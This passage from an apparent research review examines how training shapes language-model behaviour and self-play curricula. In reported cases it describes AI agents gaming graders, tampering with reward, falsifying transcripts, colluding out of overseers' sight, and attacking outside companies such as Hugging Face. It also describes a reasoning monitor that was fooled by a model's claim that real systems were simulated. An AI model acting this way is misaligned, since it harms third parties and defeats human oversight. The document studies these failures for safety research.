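| Text about AI | Bad option, covered situations | Bad option, other situations |
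|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The model with added stories of bad behavior chose the bad option about half the time, as it would have by picking at random, and the stories had no effect on the other questions. Adding stories of good behavior had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the stories didn't cover. Removing text about AI helped less, perhaps because a model can also learn about selfishness and deceit from text about people.

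Good stories still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good stories. Surprisingly, the model trained with added bad stories now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. If so, removing every description of misconduct from the training text could backfire.

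Adding the good stories only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers could add them by training an existing model further. Average performance on tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. The post-training consisted of imitating good answers and learning from preferences between answers. It didn't include long reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earns reward, so the experiment measures what the prior contains, but not whether the stories' benefit would last through such training.

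### From cheating to wider misconduct

A model that learns one cheat may also become more willing to do other bad things. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom summarize a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments became misaligned more broadly.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model as large as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent cheating. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then behaved much worse in simulations. It broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, attacked outside companies to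 get an answer key and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in the same tests. This is good evidence that the training on hackable tasks caused the attacks, although one such model isn't enough to tell how often such training would lead to them.

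In one simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared real and then attacked the company. The notes may have given it the idea, since text that condemns misconduct usually has to describe it.

The results partly support both sides of the reward-button argument. Hacker-Opus expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, which is more than a habit of using particular cheats. But it behaved well when there was no clear grader or when no bad action would earn a high reward. Its misconduct therefore depended on the situation, as TurnTrout expected. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand.

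This also complicates the idea that training selects a bad character. A model playing a malicious character would presumably also misbehave when nobody was grading it. A closer human parallel might be an employee who will do anything to meet a target but is pleasant the rest of the time.

The researchers recommend attacking training environments in advance to find their flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and using "inoculation prompting". Developers using this technique tell the model in the training prompt that the cheat is acceptable, so that cheating is no longer evidence of a dishonest character. The same principle applied in the experiment where users explicitly asked for insecure code. The researchers expect cheating to become harder to eliminate as models improve, so they see inoculation as a way to limit the damage from cheats that developers miss.

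### Training good traits by the same route

If training can spread bad behavior from one task to others, it may also spread good behavior. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model create difficult conversations in 12 fields. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 working robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating all of them for a cosmetic change.

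Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the reward was based on those criteria. The researchers trained one model on 5% this data and 95% standard reinforcement-learning data, and compared it with a model trained on only standard data with the same computing power. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

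In a stricter experiment, all of the special data was about health, but the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code. Its training had rewarded honest medical advice, so the improvement can't come from practicing honest programming. A shared disposition is a natural explanation, but it probably links these behaviors only weakly. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1.

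The model trained on all the fields also resisted harmful prompts better, and it kept more of its good behavior after the researchers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The most important test here would be a long period of reinforcement learning in which honest work fails and cheating succeeds, and neither of these tests quite does that. Hacker-Opus went through something close to it and became willing to attack other companies, despite its good starting behavior.

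### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

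OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness couldn't be exploited in the way the task required.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to make the scoring program pass them. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. On July 11, the board's main project became an attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined it.

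The agents already knew how to produce the secret strings. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check they expected, so a simpler cheat would have worked.

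The agents therefore got a description of the grader from human text. That description was wrong about this test, and the agents put great effort into defeating a check that didn't exist. They also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The reasoning of the agents that joined the attack shows that they recognized it as outside their assigned tasks. But at least some agents could recognize the plan as wrong and act on that. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, a commenter asked for the name of an agent that had called the plan malicious and refused to take part, so that people could honor it.

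METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation examined agents that had used the board, a small minority of those launched, so the share that joined the attack is weak evidence of how a typical agent would behave.

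The incident also does not show reinforcement learning discovering the plan. The agents were taking a test, and the knowledge and tendencies they used came from earlier training. Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating in training is a plausible risk factor in recent incidents of this kind. On the impossible tasks, no honest strategy could succeed.

### Was it humanlike?

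People can conceive of everything the agents did. Examples of students colluding, employees falsifying records and hackers breaking into companies are easy to find in human writing. By that standard, each part of the plan was probably human-plausible, even though nobody would expect Hugging Face to approve of it.

The plan as a whole is harder to classify. Few people would attack an outside company over several days to learn how a test is marked, and finding 700 who would do it together would be even harder. A person would risk their career and a criminal record, and would need sleep. The agents had nothing comparable to lose, and one of the models involved was an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The agents' methods were familiar, but by human standards the effort and risk seem out of proportion to the goal. A researcher could test this impression by measuring the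 probability a base model assigns to the agents' decisions, both individually and together, but METR's investigation addressed other questions.

### Easier to recognize, still hard to catch

The optimists' best reply is that misconduct people have already described is easier to foresee, recognize and train against than a strategy nobody has imagined. This extends the point Marks and colleagues make about auditors.

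Some evidence supports this. Researchers have named kinds of misconduct and built tests for them, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their case studies include models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and their earlier experiments included models using blackmail to avoid being shut down. Training on good traits reduced several kinds of misconduct at once. After UK testers found Astra attacking outside targets, a plain statement of what was out of bounds made the attacks much less common.

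Anthropic's assessment of four incidents involving its own models partly supports the reply. During cybersecurity exercises, a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, while maintaining in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, which it had already seen in milder forms, rather than to a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

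But Anthropic hadn't learned from its pre-release tests that the problem was this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company knew the type of misconduct but not which situation would bring it out. Hacker-Opus presents the same difficulty, since Qi, Wright and colleagues say normal tests of its behavior give very little sign that anything is wrong.

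Familiarity can also make misconduct harder to notice. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have caught the other two incidents the company studied in depth, but it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behavior reliably.

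## Tasks and curricula that models write for themselves

On-policy training can go well past its starting point if there is always a next task that is slightly too hard. Human-written problem sets soon run out of such tasks. *Frontier Learning* points out that the useful part of any fixed pool shrinks as the model improves, because a problem that the policy always solves or never solves produces no update. The paper proposes problem generators whose settings the training program can search for the right difficulty, but someone has to write the generators. A more ambitious approach is to let the model write the tasks.

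### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model act as both proposer and solver. Every task consists of a Python program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
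- **Induction:** write a program from a few input-output pairs and a short description, which must also work on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few tasks that it wrote earlier and writes a new one, with instructions to make it different. (For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.)
2. Python runs the program. The task survives only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice.
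3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. The solver earns reward for correct answers and the proposer for the difficulty of the task. Both rewards update the same network.

The researchers supplied a single example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

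r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Zhao and colleagues say this favors tasks of moderate difficulty. Taken literally, it pays most for the hardest task that the solver completes at least once. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four in eight earn only 0.5. But the proposer can't count on that one success. If the solver's true chance on a task is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is:

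1 − p − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate p is about 26%. For a task that the solver completes once in a million attempts, the expected reward is about 0.000007, so the proposer gains almost nothing by writing tasks that are far too hard for the solver.

The table compares the resulting model with others that started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and trained on problems people collected. The scores are averages over three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

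| Model | Human-collected training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before self-play | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after self-play | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The 15-point gain in mathematics is surprising because the model had practiced only on code puzzles. Models trained on human-written mathematics problems still did better.

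"Zero data" describes only the tasks, since the network had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Its gains from self-play depended on this earlier training. The coding models gained 5.7 points overall at 3 billion parameters, about 10 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, which started far behind the coding models, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from a method that used human-collected problems.

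The paper's one safety warning also concerns Llama. During self-play, the model occasionally wrote chains of thought that worried the researchers, who print an example, call it an "uh-oh moment" and ask for work on safety-aware training. The training setup rewarded only writing and solving puzzles, so it did not directly reward such text. It is unclear whether self-play caused these few passages, since Llama may have learned to write that way in pretraining. Finding out would require counting how often the starting model writes similar things when given the same tasks.

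### How a curriculum could get past the prior

Practice on short tasks can make a model much more likely to complete a long one, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. Its chance of completing the task is 0.1¹², or 10⁻¹². If practice on easier tasks first raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9¹², or 28%.

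In principle, the reward in Absolute Zero would produce this curriculum by itself. The table gives the proposer's expected reward for tasks of different lengths, assuming eight attempts at each:

| Chance of getting each step right | One-step task | Two-step task | 12-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.07 | Practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

At first, single-step tasks give the highest reward. Once the solver gets single steps right half the time, two-step tasks give a higher reward. By the time it gets single steps right nine times in ten, a 12-step task that it had almost no chance of solving at the start gives close to the maximum reward.

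This is the best argument that training can take a model far from its prior. Each step in the finished solution was a one-in-ten choice, so training never needed a lucky sample. But the base model would write the whole solution only once in a trillion attempts, which puts it far outside what is human-plausible.

The argument works because the solution's length made it hard to find. Suppose instead that 11 of the steps are ordinary and the twelfth needs an idea that the model has one time in a billion. Practice can make the ordinary steps reliable, but the model will still find the whole solution only about three times in ten billion attempts. The curriculum would need an easier task that leads toward the strange idea, and the proposer would have to think of that task. The intermediate tasks must also be checkable, which is easy for programs but much harder for, say, an early step in a scientific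 discovery.

### A proposer with the same blind spots

The proposer samples its tasks from the same network whose limits those tasks are supposed to overcome. It could leave out a necessary intermediate task, as the language model in ELLM left out the wooden pickaxe, and the solver would never practice that task.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coding models outperform their base models. They measured pass@k on two programming tests and AIME. As is usual for RLVR, the trained models scored higher than the base models at small k but lower at large k.

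However, the base models' lead at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play preserves the base model's range better than standard RLVR does, and they suggest that the variety of self-written tasks may explain this. They also argue formally that self-play cannot leave the base model's support, but under the strict definition of support this rules out very little. The measurements are more informative and show no sign that self-play moves beyond the base model's range at these model sizes.

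The tests might have missed one, though, because people wrote all the problems for other people. If self-play had taught the model to handle long chains of operations that nobody would put in a programming exercise, these tests would provide little evidence of it.

Chae and colleagues found that the proposed questions got harder over time, as the 12-step example requires. But the policy's entropy fell, so its outputs became less varied. The fall was slower in a 3-billion-parameter version whose proposer received no updates. The researchers suggest that updating one network for both roles doubles the pressure on it to produce less varied outputs. Rewarding the proposer most when the solver succeeded half the time didn't help, and validation accuracy ended 2% lower.

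A proposer's tasks can become less varied because the proposer is rewarded for each task separately. Once it finds a template that gives the right difficulty, it can earn nearly full reward by filling in new numbers.

### When the model also marks the answers

Absolute Zero at least has Python to say which answers are right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that too. They made two copies of a base model, one to propose mathematics questions (they call it the Challenger) and one to solve them. For each question the solver gives ten answers, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the proposer's reward before deductions is:

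1 − 2|p − ½|

This score is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. To penalize repetition, the program groups questions in the same batch that share much of their wording, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group.

The deduction is small enough that a repeated template can still earn more than a new question. Suppose a template fills a quarter of the batch and always splits the solver's answers evenly. Each copy earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while an entirely new question on which 80% of the answers agree earns only about 0.4. A proposer could also avoid the deduction entirely by rewording the template enough to escape the grouping. Even so, the deduction raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score after training from 45.8 to 49.1.

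The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to about 49. Training on human-labeled problems did only slightly better. Absolute Zero reached 46.4 when Huang and colleagues ran it on the same base model. Questions written by the base model, without proposer training, raised the score to 45.0, about a third of the full gain.

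Then it stopped working. Huang and colleagues followed both the standard version and one in which a single network played both roles, and had a stronger model, Gemini, estimate how often the majority answer was right:

| Round | Two networks: score | Two networks: correct labels | One network: score | One network: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
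| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher figures for the standard version, falling from 79% to 63% over three rounds. As the questions got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often, so the solver trained on its own mistakes.

Incorrect labels don't fully explain why some models get worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-written material may also reduce a model's diversity or amplify its biases.

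Majority voting also makes it harder for a model to escape its prior. If the solver answers 17 in five of its ten attempts and 23 in one, training will reward 17 and discourage 23, even if 23 is correct. A rare discovery is a minority answer, so R-Zero suppresses it. Absolute Zero could reward it, because it checks answers with Python regardless of how many attempts agree.

### Where new information comes from

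A model that trains on tasks it writes for itself needs information from outside the model. Absolute Zero gets this by running programs, which can show that the model predicted the wrong result. R-Zero treats the majority of the model's own answers as correct, so it has no way to detect when the majority is wrong.

Some successors use outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) attributes the weak results of earlier self-play on open-ended questions to a lack of diverse data and tools, and trains agents that can search for answers. Search gives the agents more to learn from, but the new facts come mostly from text, so training still depends on what people have written.

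Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, kept the loop closed but added a third role, a judge that scores answers to questions with no single right answer. A fixed judge sets a ceiling, because once the solver has learned every distinction the judge can make, the scores have nothing more to teach it. So Chu and colleagues train the judge as well. They recognize that this looks circular, and they avoid using the judge's own scores as its lessons. Instead, they build pairs of answers in which one ought to be better because of how it was made:

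- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the question should beat one written in a single attempt.

J-Zero's performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods in the comparison declined after two. J-Zero also beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them.

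That is an advance in keeping self-play stable, but the pairs are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. An assembled answer is likely to be longer as well as better, so a judge could learn to reward length. Tests from outside the loop can catch this if they don't also favor longer answers.

### Writing stepping stones to unsolved problems

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, went back to the hardest case, problems on which direct training stalls. They took mathematics problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed 128 times out of 128 and made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its training works like this:

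1. The teacher writes a small set of questions with answers.
2. The student trains on them for a few steps.
3. The student attempts a sample of the hard problems.
4. The teacher earns reward for the student's improvement.
5. When the improvement is large enough, the better student becomes the new starting point.

Training on the teacher's best questions along with the hard problems roughly doubled pass@32 on the MATH set, a gain of 9.3 points over training on the hard problems alone. On HARP, another mathematics set, the gain was 4.2 points. Spending the extra computing power on more attempts at the hard problems didn't produce the same improvement.

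The trained teacher had learned to write useful exercises, but it was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems. The exercises did not have to be correct to be useful. Of the questions that led to a new starting point, about 63% made mathematical sense and only 33% came with a correct answer. When teachers were instead rewarded for questions that the student got right about half the time, more of their answers were correct (55%), but their students did worse. These teachers had lost about 70% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for real improvement had kept it.

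This is the best evidence in these experiments that the collapse of diversity comes from the reward and isn't inevitable. A teacher rewarded for difficulty can keep reusing a template that stays difficult. Rewarding the student's improvement instead discourages repetition, because a student soon stops improving from the same exercise. This takes more computing power, since every reward for the teacher requires a short training run for the student.

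It is less clear that the student got past its prior. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as one in 43, and when Sundaram and colleagues sampled the base model again, it solved about 8% of the supposedly impossible problems within 32 attempts. They describe the method as a way to reach knowledge that the pretrained model has but can't normally use. That may be right, but the same description could be applied to almost any curriculum after it has worked.

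The stepping stones also tend to resemble problems a good tutor would set. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examines the most helpful self-written stepping stone for each of 100 hard competition problems. Most replaced large numbers with small ones or simplified the conditions, for example by fixing a variable, and very few taught a mathematical trick. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) explicitly prompts for such problems, quoting the advice to solve a simpler related problem first. The human prior seems to be useful here because it contains ways of teaching, which may help with problems that the solutions it contains don't cover.

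### Twenty solutions from a teacher

If a model can't write the missing stepping stone, someone else can. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a method that adds a little outside help where sampling fails. It first draws up to 256 answers to each problem, three times over, and sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success took:

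| Group | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | None within 256 |

It takes 20 problems from the last two groups, the ten in each that lie closest to the lower group's limit. A teacher supplies worked solutions, which the model learns to imitate. The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that are hard enough to be worthwhile but that it solves often enough to learn from. The process repeats with fresh sampling, so three rounds need only about 60 worked solutions.

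Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the base models, while RLVR without the extra steps lowered it by half a point. This is a much clearer expansion than Chae and colleagues found for self-play, and it fits the earlier finding that imitating a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve.

But the result provides little evidence about whether a model can escape its own prior by itself, because the new ideas came from the teacher and moved the model toward the teacher's prior. The headline figure also combines the effects of the worked solutions and the careful choice of problems, so we can't tell which mattered more. The result does suggest that a small amount of outside information, provided where the model is stuck, can help more than much further sampling.

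### Worlds written in code

A model can write the whole environment in which an agent learns. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended OMNI, in which a language model chose interesting tasks from a fixed world. Their system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed and works through a cycle:

1. A language model reads a handful of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
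2. A language model writes Python code for it, including the physical layout, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error and gets up to five tries to repair it.
3. A further language-model judgement compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. An agent, in this case a simulated R2D2 robot that can turn, jump and roll forward or back, trains on the task by reinforcement learning.
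5. An automatic detector decides whether it succeeded, and the task joins the archive as a success or a failure.

Faldor and colleagues argue that a system that writes tasks in Python could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate, because Python can express any computation. Their system currently writes tasks for only one physics simulator.

The space of possible tasks is enormous, and human taste determines which small part of it the agent visits. Faldor and colleagues rely on human taste with good reason, since most possible environments are trivial, repetitive or hopeless, and earlier attempts to define "interesting" by formula failed once a system optimized for the formula. But the agent never gets a task that no person would find interesting, even one it would have learned from.

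The robot may not cross the bridge in a way a person would expect, because its policy doesn't come from human text and the reward measures only its progress. The same language model also writes the reward, so a mistake in the code can reward cheating on a sensible task. The NetHack agent found its false oracle through a faulty check of this kind.

### Learners that never read human text

The most direct way to escape the human prior is to start without one. *LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to self-play systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, also applied the method to chess and shogi. These programs started with random weights and the rules of the game, and improved by playing against themselves. Each program always faced an opponent about as strong as itself, so the curriculum got harder as the program improved,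 and the rules determined the winner.

Language-model self-play is named after self-play in games such as Go, but it lacks two advantages of the original. Go doesn't need a model to propose tasks, because every game starts from the same position and the difficulty comes from the opponent. The rules also determine the score of a finished game, so it can't drift as the majority vote in R-Zero can.

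Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to train a network to predict data through self-play, the way AlphaZero learned to play games. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from those before it. Neither network trains on human-made data.

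The obvious reward for the generator would be the learner's prediction error. Cowsik and colleagues considered this and rejected it, since a program can raise the error as much as it likes by adding random bytes. It is the television showing static again. They reward sequences that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn:

r = |Σ Pⱼ · gⱼ · dⱼ|

The sum runs over the learner's weights. The gradient g is how the error on this sequence changes with each weight, d is the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, and P scales each weight by the optimizer's step size. A sequence that the learner already predicts well has a gradient near zero. Pure noise has a large gradient, but it points in no particular direction relative to past learning, so the terms mostly cancel. The reward is high when the learner can still learn from the sequence and doing so would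 move the weights further in the direction they have been moving.

The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA that it had never trained on. Its prediction error fell smoothly as they spent more computing power on self-play, following a curve of the form:

error = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing power, and the other letters are constants fitted for each type of data. The exponents α, which measure how quickly the error falls, were comparable to those for training directly on natural data. Drawing programs at random from a fixed distribution, instead of using a generator that adapts, was much slower.

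A curriculum can therefore find structure that is useful in the human world without any data from it. A comparable rate of improvement doesn't imply a comparable level of performance, though. The learner can pick up repetition, copying and nesting, which occur in many types of data, but it can't deduce the word for a kitten. Human choices also had an indirect influence, because the researchers tuned the training settings using the error on web text and DNA, and chose the reward after trying several others.

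The generator still has a prior, because a KL penalty keeps it near a distribution in which every extra instruction makes a program less likely. This prior is a preference for short programs and doesn't come from human text. Knowing that preference could help someone predict what the generator would explore, but common sense about people wouldn't.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton made the general argument for this direction in 2025, when they announced an era of experience. By experience they mean what an agent learns from acting and observing the results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this era as one in which experience becomes an increasingly important source of improvement. A learner that only imitates human text can't be expected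 to find much that people haven't already found, but an agent that can test its ideas against the world doesn't have this limit.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks. If a system ever becomes much more capable than people, it may have little left to learn from problems that people write.

AlphaZero is the strongest evidence for this view, but it worked in a setting where experience is easy to generate and every outcome is certain. The results with language models are more mixed. Absolute Zero gained a lot from tasks it could check by running code, and it gained more when the base model had learned more from human data. R-Zero trained only on its own outputs, and its performance collapsed after a few rounds. Both results fit Silver and Sutton's emphasis on interaction with the world, and neither suggests that human data has stopped being useful.

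If the field develops as predicted, the optimistic claim that language-model priors keep exploration human-plausible would matter less over time, because the prior would have the most influence at the beginning and weaken with each round of experience.

### New skills and new goals

A policy can depart from the human prior in skill, by doing things the base model would practically never have done, or in goals, by pursuing something other than what people set for it. AlphaZero departed in skill as completely as any program has, but it only ever used that skill to try to win. Hacker-Opus, the Anthropic model trained on hackable tasks, departed in goals instead. Its behavior came to center on satisfying the grader, though it used types of attack that people already know.

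Writing its own tasks mainly gives a model a way to escape in skill. Whether its goals can move depends more on what decides success:

| System | Source of the tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | The solver's majority answer |
| J-Zero | A copy of the model | A judge that trains in the same loop |
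| Teacher and student | A copy of the model | Progress on human-written problems |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model | Code that a language model wrote |

Yang and colleagues rank such systems by who does the work during training. At the lowest level, people judge every answer. At the highest, which they call idealized, the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. They stress that people may still supply the objectives, tools and safety limits at every level. A developer can therefore let the model write tasks while still controlling the goal, as in the teacher-student experiment, where the model wrote its own exercises but only progress on real problems counted.

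A fixed criterion doesn't guarantee good goals. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, but the proposer gets as much reward for tangled, pointless programs as for useful ones if they have the right difficulty. If the solver learned to exploit a flaw in the checking, the proposer would also be rewarded for writing more tasks that allow the exploit, as long as it worked only some of the time.

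When a system's criterion can itself change, the change may go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues warn that the parts of such a system may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. They recommend measuring the feedback's accuracy separately from the model's ability. Test scores alone would have missed the problem in R-Zero, where the share of correct labels fell by more than 20 percentage points between the first and third rounds while the model's scores were still rising.
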